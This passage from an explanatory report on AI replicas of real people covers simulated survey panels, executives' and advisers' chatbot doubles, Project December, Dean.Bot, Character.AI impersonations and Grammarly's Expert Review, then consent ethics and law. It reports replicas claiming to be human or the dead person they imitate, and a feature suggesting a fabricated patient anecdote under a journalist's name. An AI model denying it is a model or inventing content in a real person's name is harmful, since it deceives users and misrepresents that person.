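The second average covers only the people she asked. If the replicas are too favourable to a product by the same amount throughout the panel, the correction removes the bias. The method is safe even with poor replicas, but it is worth the trouble only with good ones, because the number of people she needs to ask depends on r, the correlation between people's answers and their replicas' answers. With a very large panel and the best weighting of the replicas' answers, the number of people she needs for the same precision falls by a fraction r². At the Columbia study's correlation of 0.20, she could ask 960 people instead of 1,000, and at 0.6 she could ask 640.

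*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* notes that researchers and others have downloaded the Twin-2K-500 dataset thousands of times, and that people are building and selling replicas faster than anyone is validating them. Social scientists risk little when they use replicas to find confusing questions before a survey, because real respondents will still answer the final version. They risk more if they publish simulated answers as findings, because those findings don't rest on real respondents' answers.

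### Harm to people who were never asked

A false reading about prescriptions could hurt people. Patients may leave a prescription at the pharmacy because they can't afford it, fear side effects or forget. If their replicas are too rational, as the Columbia replicas were, CVS might wrongly conclude that a clear explanation of the benefits would solve the problem. It would then spend its money on better messages when some patients needed a lower price. No public evidence shows that CVS made this mistake, but its patients would have trouble noticing if it did.

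The risk is greater for groups that researchers rarely reach, because there is less data to build and check replicas of their members. CVS cites immunocompromised patients as a group that its replicas make easier to study. A simulation that exaggerates differences between groups could lead a company to believe that these patients all want the same thing.

In politics, simulating public opinion could also change it. Stromer-Galley worries that politicians will ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public, who will take it as a description of themselves. She grants that politicians have never had access to true public opinion, since focus groups left out both the poor and the rich and included too many middle-class white people. But a real participant can object to the question or bring up a problem that nobody else had thought of. A mayor who asks replicas about bus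 timetables may get an accurate answer but never learn that the bus stop is too dangerous to use.

### Results that stay private

Outsiders mostly hear about commercial simulations from the companies that sell them and from satisfied customers. Simile's website, for instance, quotes praise from executives at CVS, the drinks company Suntory and the Brazilian bank Itaú. Customers whose simulations failed are unlikely to appear there, so the testimonials can't show how often the product works.

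Even the companies that use replicas may not know whether the replicas picked the best product. If a company launches the product its replicas liked best and it sells well, one they rejected might still have sold better, and sales figures would not show this. To find out, the company would have to launch some products that the replicas disliked, or at least test them on real people, which would use up much of the time and money the replicas were supposed to save.

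Vendors could settle much of the argument over accuracy without revealing their customers' confidential information. Before an independent pollster publishes a survey, a vendor could post its simulated results for every question, alongside simple estimates based on older polls. After a few dozen surveys, anyone could see whether the simulated results had been more accurate than the estimates.

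## Cases of replicas that speak in a real person's name

Market researchers usually combine the answers of many replicas, so a wrong answer about one customer makes little difference to her. But when a replica gives advice or campaigns for votes, people connect each reply with a particular person, who may have to explain it if it is foolish or untrue. Some people made their own replica, while others first learned about theirs from the news.

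### Executives and experts who copied themselves

Jeremy Allaire is chief executive of Circle, which issues cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he built a replica of himself with Claude to help him draft his writing. He gave it his podcast interviews, public writing and a collection of internal communications. The drafts impressed him so much that he opened the replica, which he calls the "Jeremy Allaire skill", to his more than 1,000 employees. They can discuss ideas with it before bringing them to him.

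Consent and disclosure are about as clear here as they can be, since Allaire chose the material himself and employees can tell from the name that they are dealing with software. But as with any replica, an employee can't easily tell Allaire's opinions from the model's guesses. An employee who gets an unfavorable answer about an idea may drop it, and Allaire can correct the answer only if he hears about it. Using internal messages also carries some risk, since a remark that Allaire wrote for three colleagues could turn up in an answer to anyone in the company.

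Other people use replicas because they get more requests than they can answer. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast about product management, sends some of the people who want his advice to Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. He made it with Delphi, a company that turns a person's content into a chatbot with a similar voice. The journalist Sarah Kessler asked Lennybot for advice on launching an imaginary peanut brittle company. When she said her customers were children, it replied that her customers were really the children's parents.

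The advice is sensible, but many business advisers would say the same, so it's hard to tell how much of it comes from Rachitsky. He is pleased with the replica, but he has also become an adviser to Delphi, which gives him an interest in the company's success.

Some replicas serve people who can't afford the person they imitate. Alisa Cohn, an executive coach, recommends hers to such clients. Greg Buzek, who advises retailers, charges $30 a month for a chatbot that discusses some of the research he provides to large companies. These customers might otherwise get no advice. But they are paying partly for Buzek's name, which is less of a guarantee the further their questions are from his research.

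Students at Harvard Business School can practise a pitch on video avatars of their professors, which ask follow-up questions and give advice. Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer there with more than 500 students a year, offered his AI double for student meetings. "That didn't go very well," he told Kessler. "They actually want to meet me." The students knew the double was an AI, so they could decline to meet it.

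All these people chose to be copied. The start-up Sensay plans to offer companies an AI version of a departing employee, which would stay on as a sort of consultant. Well-documented cases of employees copied from their work records are hard to find. Such an employee would have much less control than Allaire, because her employer would hold her emails and choose which ones to use, and could keep running the replica after she had joined a competitor. Former colleagues would probably ask it why she had made certain decisions, and it would have to guess if she hadn't written down her reasons.

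### A replica of a dead partner

In September 2020, a Canadian writer named Joshua Barbeau talked all night to a replica of his girlfriend, Jessica Pereira, who had died almost eight years earlier. He used Project December, a website that ran on GPT-3. He typed in a few of Pereira's old messages and a short description of her, and the model filled in everything else. When he asked the replica whether it was really her, it answered that of course it was. Jason Fagone reported the story in the San Francisco Chronicle in 2021.

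Barbeau had set up the replica himself, so he knew this was false. Barbeau decided to copy Pereira, who had never agreed to it and could not object to anything the replica wrote in her name. A dead person's partner, parents and friends may all have messages from that person, and any of them could make a replica that the others would hate.

A replica of a dead person can go out of date even though she can no longer change her mind, because people will want to talk to it about their lives now. A replica of a woman who died in 2012 has to make up her opinion of the Covid pandemic, or of how her boyfriend has changed since her death.

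Project December lost access to GPT-3 after its developer, Jason Rohrer, refused OpenAI's request to add filters and monitoring. A mourner who relies on a replica can therefore lose it because of a dispute between two companies. Other businesses now offer similar services, which Simon-Lawrence (2026) calls "death tech" in *His Girlfriend Died. Eight Years Later, An AI Version Of Her Replied*.

### A presidential candidate's bot

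In January 2024, Dean Phillips was running against President Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination. The Washington Post reported that two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who supported Phillips had commissioned a chatbot of him, Dean.Bot, through their super PAC, We Deserve Better. A super PAC can raise unlimited money to support a candidate but may not coordinate its spending with the candidate's campaign. Delphi, the company behind Lennybot, built the bot with OpenAI's technology. Voters could talk to it on a website with a notice that it was an AI tool and not the real Phillips.

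Days before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, and Delphi took the bot down. OpenAI said that its rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. It objected to this kind of use, not to any particular answer the bot had given. The rule on campaigning applied even to labelled bots, so the notice on the website did not exempt this one.

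Phillips had not necessarily approved the bot's answers, even though its makers wanted him to win. The legal separation between the group and the campaign would have made it awkward for his staff to check them. If a voter had asked about a policy he had never discussed, the bot might have stated a position in his name that nobody on his staff had seen. The voter would have learned from the notice that a program wrote the answer, but not whether Phillips agreed with it.

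Phillips left the race in March 2024 and endorsed Biden. If Dean.Bot had still been using its January material, it would have kept producing arguments against Biden.

### Chatbots made by strangers

On Character.AI, users can create a chatbot of anyone by giving it a name, a picture and a description. In October 2024, an alert from Google led Drew Crecente to a chatbot with the name and yearbook photo of his daughter Jennifer. Her former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. US newspapers reported that Character.AI removed the chatbot after her uncle, Brian Crecente, complained publicly. The company said the chatbot had broken its rules on impersonation.

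The chatbot's profile presented Jennifer as an expert on video games and journalism. Her uncle is a well-known games journalist, so the profile seems to have mixed up the two. There is no sign that the chatbot's maker used anything Jennifer had written, so it was hardly a replica of her. Her father was distressed to find that it used her name and face, and a more accurate replica might have distressed him more.

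Later that month, The Telegraph found chatbots of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died, on the site, and Character.AI removed those too. Removal after a complaint helps only people who find out that the chatbot exists. Crecente had set up an alert for his daughter's name, which few people do, and an alert for a common name would mostly return results about other people. Anyone can also recreate a removed chatbot in a few minutes.

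Telling users that they are talking to a machine is harder when the machine is playing a person. In *The Ticker Tape*, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips describes asking several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. A Character.AI bot of Oscar Wilde answered, "I am quite human, I assure you". A chatbot on the service Nastia also claimed to be human, while Pi AI said it was not.

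The Wilde bot was in character when it said it was human, because the real Wilde would have said the same. Nobody is likely to think that Wilde, who died in 1900, is writing the replies, but the more faithfully a model plays a living person, the more likely it is to deny being a model. Operators therefore need to put the warning that it is a model on the page around the conversation, where the replica can't contradict it.

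Andelka Phillips also reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026, and worries that its users' conversations may be sold or licensed. Many users have told these chatbots things they would not tell their friends. A buyer could use the conversations to build replicas of the users.

### Writing advice in other people's names

Grammarly, a program that helps people improve their writing, added a feature called Expert Review for paying customers in August 2025. *Class Action Complaint* (Angwin, 2026) describes what happened when a customer with a $12-a-month subscription submitted a piece of writing. The software displayed a message that it was looking for experts, then another that it was "Applying ideas from" someone like the novelist Stephen King or the investigative journalist Julia Angwin. Short comments appeared beside the text under the expert's name. Clicking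 on a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert, and a button pasted an example into the text.

Angwin alleges that Grammarly never told the experts or asked their permission. On 9 March 2026, she learned that she was one of them from a newsletter by Casey Newton, another journalist whose name the feature used. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the experts also included fairly obscure academics, and that some of the experts were dead.

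Most of the comments that Angwin quotes are bland, such as "Sharpen the opening", but *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (Angwin, 2026) includes a much worse one. The software, using her name, commented on a news article about hospital websites that sent patients' private information to Facebook. It suggested replacing the first sentence with a story about a patient it had invented, called Laura. A reporter who accepted this would have put a fabrication into the news, and a human editor who made the same suggestion could lose her job. Angwin also complained that the edits made sentences "worse, more complex" (quoted in LegalReader, *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature*, 2026).

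It is unclear how much the software's advice drew on Angwin's work. She alleges that Grammarly analysed her published writing to infer what she would recommend. But any editor might tell a writer to sharpen the opening, and an ordinary writing assistant could give such advice under a famous person's name without using that person's work.

A more accurate replica would have solved only some of the problems. It would not have invented a patient in Angwin's name, and a student would have been less likely to blame her for a bad mark. But if its advice had been exactly what she would have given, Grammarly would have been selling her professional skill without paying her.

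In the company's defence, "inspired" is a weaker claim than "written", and teachers often pass on what famous authors have said about writing. But customers could easily have believed that Stephen King had agreed to lend his name, since companies usually need permission to put celebrities in their products, even if few can have believed that he was reading their essays. The comments also looked like an editor's notes on a particular sentence, whereas quoting King's published advice would have let the writer decide whether it applied.

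On 11 March 2026, Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in a federal court in New York. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent, and says there are at least hundreds of them. She is suing under New York and California laws on the commercial use of people's names, and for unjust enrichment. In an essay quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, she argues that New York's century-old statute already covers the case.

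In response to the publicity, Superhuman said that week that it would disable the feature. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, called the legal claims "without merit" and promised to fight them. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John G. Koeltl as the judge. No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December, so the question of whether the feature was legal remains open.

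An earlier case in the same court may encourage Angwin. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), the judge let two voice actors pursue claims that Lovo had sold AI clones of their voices, but dismissed their federal trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. He did not decide whether Lovo had broken the law.

### Who is responsible for a replica's promises

None of these disputes involved a replica making a promise that the real person refused to keep. The nearest precedent is probably a case about an ordinary customer service chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

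That chatbot spoke for the company that ran it. If Lennybot offered to invest in someone's start-up, it would likewise be natural to hold Rachitsky responsible, because he runs the replica and sends people to it. Responsibility would have been much less clear if Dean.Bot had promised a voter a tax cut. We Deserve Better paid for the bot, Delphi built it and OpenAI supplied the model, but the voter would probably have blamed Phillips, who may have had the least control of anyone involved. OpenAI got the bot taken offline, although it had no connection to his campaign.

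An operator can avoid some of these problems by stating what a replica has no authority to do. Circle, for instance, could tell employees that the replica's approvals don't count until Allaire confirms them. This would prevent unauthorised spending, but it would not help an employee who abandons a good idea after the replica criticises it.

People who control their own replicas can also update them. If Allaire changes his mind about a product, he can add a note to the replica's material, but he would have to remember to do this for every opinion he revises, including those he doesn't realise the replica is passing on. Angwin could not have corrected her replica, because she didn't know about it.

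### Which cases become public

These cases are a poor guide to how often replicas cause harm. Angwin might still not know about her replica if Newton had not tested the feature and written about it. In March she wrote that there was no public list of the experts and she hoped to get one through the lawsuit. Some of the less famous academics may never have found out. Unlike most people, Newton and Angwin also have large audiences and know how to get a company's attention.

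Private impersonation is even less likely to be reported. If a man builds a replica of his former partner from her messages on his own computer and uses it to write to her friends in her name, the friends may just think she has become unpleasant. Nobody will count this as a case involving AI unless someone finds the program.

Reports of authorised replicas, by contrast, probably overrepresent successes, as testimonials for commercial simulations do. Shipley was frank about his failure, but an executive whose replica embarrassed him in front of his staff might not want to tell a journalist about it.

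Even a low error rate could produce many bad answers. At 100 conversations a day, Lennybot has about 36,500 a year. If it misstated Rachitsky's views in one of every 1,000 conversations, about 37 conversations a year would be affected. At one in ten, 3,650 would be. Nobody has published figures from which to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

Rachitsky could estimate how often his replica tells people something he doesn't believe by reading a random sample of the transcripts, with the users' permission, and marking the answers he disagrees with. If he read 200 conversations and found no mistakes, he could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all conversations contained one, which could still be up to 550 conversations a year.

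## Ethical arguments about consent to being simulated

Rachitsky agreed to be copied, but not to any particular answer that Lennybot gives in his name. He could hardly do that, because he doesn't know what people will ask it. The same is true of anyone who consents to a replica, so it helps to ask exactly what they have consented to.

### Four acts that consent might cover

Making and using a replica involves at least four acts, and a person might accept some of them and refuse others:

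- collecting data about her
- building a replica from the data
- putting a new question to the replica
- publishing its answer

A nurse who gives a researcher a two-hour interview about her life controls what he learns by choosing what to tell him. If he then builds a replica of her from the interview, he can ask it whether she would help a dying patient end his life. The replica can answer even if she deliberately avoided the subject. The Stanford interview replicas constantly went beyond what participants had said, since participants had hardly ever stated their answers to the political questions in their interviews.

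A researcher who has built a replica of a nurse could ask her permission before each new question, but in a survey this would defeat the purpose, since asking her the question itself would be just as easy. It would be more practical to let her rule out subjects in advance, such as her health or her employer, and to limit who may use the replica. Publication needs a separate agreement because a single answer under her name could get her fired, though an average over a thousand replicas reveals almost nothing about her.

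Medical researchers have a similar problem with stored blood, because donors agree to storage before anyone knows what tests scientists will invent. Many donors give broad consent and rely on a committee to review later uses. But a genetic test detects something in the sample, while a replica may produce an opinion the person it simulates has never held.

### Objections to accurate and inaccurate replicas

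The nurse can therefore object whether the replica is right or wrong. If it is right, the researcher has learned something she kept to herself. He has attributed a view to her that she doesn't hold if it is wrong, and she may be unable to correct it without revealing her real one. For example, if her colleagues hear that she opposes assisted dying, she can't deny it without disclosing a view she wanted to keep private.

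One might expect better replicas to misrepresent people less as they intrude more. But McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that damage to a person's reputation can also grow with accuracy. People blame a crude model's strange answers on the model, and an accurate model's strange answers on the person. With invented numbers, suppose a poor replica is wrong 35% of the time and its audience believes 20% of its answers, while a good one is wrong 10% of the time and its audience believes 90%. If people believe right and wrong answers equally often, the share of answers that are both wrong and believed is:

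poor replica: 0.35 × 0.20 = 7%

good replica: 0.10 × 0.90 = 9%

The better replica spreads slightly more false beliefs about the nurse, and it also gives away far more true ones.

People guess each other's opinions all the time without asking permission, which is a good reason to think that guessing is not wrong in itself. The nurse's friends, for example, may well have discussed what she would do for a dying patient. But listeners know that a friend's guess is only a guess, and a friend can't produce thousands of guesses overnight for an insurer.

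### Public data and the people around a replica

Requiring consent is harder to justify when the data are already public. Chess players have always studied their opponents' published games, and training a model on those games could be seen as more of the same. McIlroy-Young and colleagues answer that a model may find patterns that no human would notice, and can apply them to situations the opponent has never faced. They compare rehearsing a first date on a replica to the film *Groundhog Day*, in which a man relives the same day until he gets it right. People normally have to reveal something of themselves to learn private things about someone else, but a replica lets them learn these things without revealing anything in return and without the other person knowing.

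They say that such use raises a natural concern about consent, but not how much a model must reveal about someone before its builder needs permission. Replicas built from social media posts have often revealed little about the individual, so the argument from superhuman insight is still fairly weak. The objection to secret rehearsal doesn't depend on such insight. A woman might be upset to learn that her date had practised on a copy of her, even if the copy had misled him.

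McIlroy-Young and colleagues also ask what the other people involved owe the person being simulated. A tutoring company might use a replica of a popular tutor while she is ill, find that parents are satisfied, and never call her back. Her agreement to temporary use would not cover permanent use, and she would have a claim to payment for either. The builder should represent her faithfully, since students will judge her by the replica. It is less clear whether students who are abusive to the replica have harmed her.

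People who make replicas of themselves consent to being simulated, but they may mislead others. A thank-you note usually shows that the sender made an effort, but a replica can send hundreds with little effort from its owner. The owner might also set it to be more polite than she is. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask whether adding politeness this way is any worse than following advice on how to write politely, which few people would call deceptive.

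Even if everyone who was copied had consented, their replicas could still harm other people. Suppose a model makes all its replicas of older women slightly too conservative. Because each replica copies a different woman, readers may treat the replicas as independent evidence and overestimate how conservative older women are. This error harms older women who were never copied, and the women who were copied could not have consented on their behalf.

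### Conditions for an acceptable replica

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed a rule for deciding when a replica is acceptable, the "minimally viable permissibility principle". It has five conditions:

1. The original gives informed consent to the creation and continued use of the replica.
2. The replica does at least some good that an outsider could recognise, so a fraudster's profits don't count.
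3. People who deal with the replica know what it is.
4. Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
5. The situation doesn't require the real person. A husband who sends a replica to listen to his wife's account of her day would fail this condition.

Under one account of informed consent, the person being copied must know who is copying her and why, and must be able to try the replica and veto it before others use it. She can withdraw at any time, and the operator has to ask for her consent again before changing the replica's form or purpose.

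Danaher and Nyholm claim only that meeting all five conditions is enough to make a replica permissible, so one that fails a condition might still be acceptable. They think the replica of Dennett meets all five. Dennett later called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw them, though a clearly labelled replica deceives nobody about what it is.

Danaher and Nyholm test the consent condition with an awkward case. A man may throw darts at a picture of his boss on his bedroom door without asking the boss, so why can't he make a replica of the boss to shout at? They reply that a replica requires much more personal data and is unlikely to stay private. Their reply is convincing if the man uses the boss's emails, but less so if he uses published speeches and keeps the replica on his own laptop. Danaher and Nyholm admit that the fourth condition may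 be the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy.

Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* argues that such conditions are insufficient without enforceable rights and data systems that support them. For example, the boss can't veto a replica he doesn't know about. Danaher and Nyholm could agree, since a principle can correctly describe what is permissible and still need a law to enforce it.

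Nyholm has since joined 22 co-authors, including Porsdam Mann and Earp, in a more flexible proposal, *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea et al., 2026). They judge each use by its harm and proportionality. Permission to use someone's information is one of four supporting values, alongside transparency, authenticity and appropriate access, and the weight of each varies between fields such as medicine and entertainment. This makes sense because a hospital and a comedy show need different rules, but it also lets a builder argue that permission matters less in their field.

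### Replicas meant to help the original or the family

Other philosophers start from the good a replica could do. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a "personalized patient preference predictor" for people who can no longer make medical decisions. If a woman were in a coma, a model trained on her digital records would estimate whether she would want an operation. She could consent to this while healthy, but if nobody had asked her before the coma, someone else would have to decide whether to build the model.

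Annoni and colleagues worry that developers would make such a tool resemble the patient, even in her manner of speaking. Her husband might then defer to it even when he knew her wishes better. The developers could avoid this by showing doctors a plain estimate with its margin of error. They could also point out that relatives sometimes guess wrong. But the Columbia replicas did poorly on questions unlike those in their data, and most people's messages contain little about life support. It would be wise to test the tool first on patients who can still say what they want.

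*The Specter of Corporate Necromancy* (Zohny, 2025) describes a thought experiment by Iglesias, Earp and colleagues in which a nuclear strike is about to kill a woman who has access to a "Duplicator". The machine can't save her, but it can make a replica, probably not conscious, that would keep up some of her relationships and influence. Iglesias and colleagues stipulate that the machine keeps her private data secure, and they suggest that leaving this replica might be better than leaving nothing behind.

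Zohny thinks this stipulation hides the main risk. Whoever hosts the replica in a century could make it advertise products or support causes she hated, and her descendants' memories of her might gradually change to match. After Fred Astaire's death, advertisers showed him dancing with a vacuum cleaner. If misusing a person's name after her death harms her, a replica that never expires exposes her to that harm indefinitely.

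A person who authorises a replica of herself could order its deletion after ten years, but Zohny notes that anyone who can talk to the replica can interview it at length and train a new model on the answers. Encryption and secure storage don't prevent this. Refusing to make a replica wouldn't fully protect her either, because a company or relative with her old messages could make one anyway. An authorised replica would at least let her record what she wanted.

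### What the word "twin" promises

Consent is informed only if people understand what they are agreeing to, so it matters what they take "digital twin" to mean. Annoni and colleagues consider three possible meanings. In the least demanding, the replica's answers are similar enough to the person's that people who know her could mistake them for hers. A stricter meaning also requires the replica to share her knowledge and memories and to behave as one coherent person at work, at home and elsewhere. The strictest adds conscious experience like hers.

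Annoni and colleagues argue that today's replicas fail on all three readings. Replicas clearly fail on the two stricter ones, since even a large archive leaves out most of a life and there is little reason to think that replicas are conscious. Their failure on the first is less clear. Annoni and colleagues rely on the Dennett experiment, in which experts did much better than chance at picking out Dennett's own answers, but some later replicas have fooled friends in short chats.

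Voinea, Porsdam Mann and Earp object to "twin" because a twin is a different person, whereas these models are meant to simulate one specific individual. They prefer "AI SIM", short for an AI simulation of an individual mind. Annoni and colleagues reply that this name implies even more psychological accuracy than "twin" does. They are more sympathetic to describing the model as an actor playing a role. *From AI SIM to AI twinning* suggests a scale from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication, so that the name can change as the technology improves.

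A replica's product name may influence how people understand it. Annoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people favoured social reform after reading about crime as a "virus" and tougher enforcement after reading about it as a "predator". They acknowledge that researchers still need to test how different names for replicas affect users.

Misreported numbers can also mislead potential participants. Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next* described the Stanford participants' answers and their replicas' as "85 percent identical", which misreads the normalised score. Someone who joined a similar study because of that article would expect a much better likeness than she would get.

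### Public figures and the dead

Anyone may quote, compare and criticise what a politician has said in public, so a program that only found and quoted her speeches would need no more permission than a journalist does. A replica makes new statements, which people can later mistake for things she said. McIlroy-Young and colleagues mention that some obituaries of Mark Felt, the secret source in the Watergate scandal, credited him with the line "Follow the money", which a screenwriter had invented for a film about the scandal.

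A builder could reduce this risk by making the replica cite a speech or vote for each answer and decline to answer when there is none. The replica would be less impressive, but voters could check its answers. The subject also matters, because voters have a good reason to ask what a senator thinks about taxes, which she votes on, but less reason to ask a replica about her marriage, even if the model's training data includes plenty of gossip columns about it.

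Danaher and Nyholm would normally allow a replica of a dead person only if that person consented while alive. Without consent, they suggest a waiting period, perhaps 70 years as in copyright, after which anyone could make a replica. They allow for exceptions, such as research on a politician. Under a 70-year rule, Barbeau would have had to wait until about 2082 to talk to a replica of Pereira. The rule would prevent most bereaved people from using a replica unless the dead person had consented, which some would think too strict.

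Replicas of people who died long ago can still raise ethical concerns. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a replica of John Stuart Mill that argues for tyranny and the subjection of women, both of which he opposed. They think making such a replica wouldn't be strictly wrong, but that a good person would avoid it.

### What the Stanford participants agreed to

In the Stanford study, Park and colleagues obtained consent from more than a thousand people, after working on the procedure with the university's ethics board for over six months. Participants received $60 for the first round and $30 for the second, plus what they earned in the games. The team told them that researchers would use their data to build models that "aim to simulate how [they] might behave in specific situations", and warned them that their personal history and political views might leak despite the use of pseudonyms.

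Participants agreed to both the interview and the replica. Their consent to later questions was broad, since nobody could list them all in advance. They agreed only to academic research, which was the main limit on who could question the replicas and why. Stanford holds the data, and the team says it won't use the interviews or replicas commercially. This restriction doesn't stop Simile from using what its founders learned about building replicas.

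The 2024 version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, announced two kinds of access, partly modelled on genome banks. Anyone could see combined results on a fixed set of tasks. Researchers who passed a review could obtain individual replicas' responses to open-ended tasks, subject to audits. In the current version, the combined results remain open, but academics can apply only for individual replicas' answers to the study's own questionnaires, games and experiments. This narrower access protects participants better because outsiders can't put new questions to a replica or copy it by interviewing it.

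The replicas also now run on a stronger model than when participants agreed to them in summer 2024. The consent procedure warned that the models "may become increasingly powerful over time", and the team promised to tell participants about changes that significantly affect their privacy. Danaher and Nyholm might want the team to ask participants whether they accept a change, not only tell them about it.

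*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulates people who use AI coding agents, gives its participants more say over the result. They choose which of their recorded chats the researchers may use. After 20 to 40 minutes, they read the simulated conversations, mark each message from "the simulated you" and rate the simulation as a whole. Reviewing a replica that can discuss anything would be harder, but even a sample of 20 answers would give people some idea of what they had agreed to.

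### Withdrawal after training

Participants in the Stanford study can withdraw at any time, even after finishing it. The team promises to honour data removal requests for 25 years, "to the best of our ability". The average participant was 48 and will be about 73 when the promise expires, while the youngest will be only 43. Some will die before then, and it is unclear whether their families could withdraw for them.

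The effect of withdrawing consent depends on how the team built the replica. With an in-context replica, the team only has to delete the transcript and survey answers. If the team trained a separate adapter on one person's data, it can delete that file too. Answers that other researchers have already downloaded are harder to recall.

It is harder to remove a person's influence from a model trained on many people's answers, like the Stanford team's fine-tuned Qwen, because each person's influence is spread across the weights. The surest method is to delete the person's answers and retrain from the start. This is feasible for an adapter trained on a thousand people, but harder for a company with data on 3 million. If one in a thousand of them withdrew each year, the company would receive about eight requests a day and would have to collect them and retrain at intervals.

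Builders can prepare for withdrawals by training a model in separate parts. If Stanford divided its 1,052 participants into 20 groups, trained an adapter on each and averaged the predictions, then when someone left, the team would retrain only the adapter for that person's group of about 53 people. This would take a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. Accuracy would probably be lower, since each adapter would learn from fewer people. Faster methods edit the weights to cancel one person's influence, but it is hard to prove that they have removed all of it.

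The information about a participant that remains in a model's weights may matter less than it seems, because one person in a thousand has little effect on the model's predictions and an operator would still need her data to make it answer as her. It matters more if the model has memorised an unusual detail about her, such as a rare illness. A truthful consent form would therefore say that the team can delete her replica, and explain separately what the team can do about models that have already learned from her answers.

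### How people feel about being simulated

Some survey evidence addresses whether consent makes replicas acceptable to the public, mostly replicas of the dead. In a study described in De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent*, the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki had US adults read about a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident, after which a company offers to create a digital version of her. Each participant read one of two versions at random, one saying that she had consented and the other that she had not.

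According to Neuroscience News' *Reviving the Dead in the Digital World*, people were significantly more willing to accept a digital version of a dead person who had consented, but many still found it socially unacceptable. When Iwasaki asked participants about their own digital resurrection, 59% were against it. He recommends prohibiting the practice unless the person agreed to it while alive. The majority is not overwhelming, but the prohibition also makes sense because a dead person can't object to an unwanted replica, while a family that wrongly goes without one loses only a possible comfort.

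Living customers also seem wary. The research firm First Insight found that 48% of consumers had never heard of digital twins, which it described as replicas that retailers build from purchases, browsing and inferred preferences. Chain Store Age's *Customers want to provide real input, not simulated feedback* reports that, after learning the definition, 69% said they would trust a retailer less if it relied on twins instead of real customer feedback. That wording encourages a negative answer because it suggests the retailer has stopped listening to its customers. Customers might have responded more favourably if the twins had supplemented real feedback, or if the retailer had asked their permission and paid them.

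## What the law protects

Few laws mention replicas of people's opinions, so anyone who objects to a replica usually has to rely on rules written for other purposes. Some protect a person's name and face, personal data or reputation, and others protect the audience against deception.

Suppose a company builds a replica of Helen Marsh, an imaginary dental receptionist, by copying her public posts into a language model's prompt. The replica produces only text, with no face or voice. The company asks it whether Marsh would support rent controls, stricter immigration rules and a ban on private schools. The table shows which rules would apply to four ways of using the replica.

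| Rule | In-house | Published under her name | Sold under her name | Published or sold without her name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US right of publicity | No | Only if it promotes something | Probably | No |
| Laws and bills on voice and visual likeness | No | No | No | No |
| EU and UK data protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while someone can identify her |
| Disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act | No | Sometimes | If buyers talk to it | As with her name |
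| Defamation | Rarely | If the answer is false and damaging | If the answer is false and damaging | Only if readers recognise her |

No court appears to have decided a case like Marsh's, so these answers are inferences from the existing rules.

### Name and likeness

In the United States, the right of publicity lets people stop others from exploiting their identity commercially. It is mostly state law and varies by state. Angwin's claim against Grammarly's owner relies on a New York statute that covers the use of a person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent.

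Marsh's best case under such a law would be against a company that sold "the Helen Marsh replica", because it would be using her name to sell a product. Her case would be weaker if the company published the replica's answers for free as political commentary, which these laws generally do not restrict. If it sold the same answers as those of "Voter 4,812", she would probably have no claim, because the right covers the use of her name and not the opinions themselves.

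Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended the state's law to voices. It also made people liable for distributing tools whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. A text-only replica doesn't produce a voice or likeness, but Tennessee still protects Marsh's name against use in advertising.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). It still needed to pass the full Senate and the House of Representatives. Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes the protection as covering "voice and visual likeness". The word "visual" makes it hard to argue that a person's opinions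 are part of her likeness. Online platforms would have to remove unlicensed deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), but Marsh could not use this requirement to have a page of text removed.

Denmark's proposal has attracted more attention, partly because reports often describe it as giving people ownership of themselves. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), one part protects everyone against realistic digital imitations of their personal characteristics, and the other protects performers. The draft's wording is narrower, since Mondaq reports that section 73a covers "personal, physical characteristics" and applies when someone makes the imitation available to the public. An in-house replica of Marsh's view of rent controls would meet neither condition, because an opinion is not a physical characteristic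 and the replica is not available to the public. People the law did protect would have to sue for compensation themselves, since the copyright act's criminal penalties would not apply, as Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* points out.

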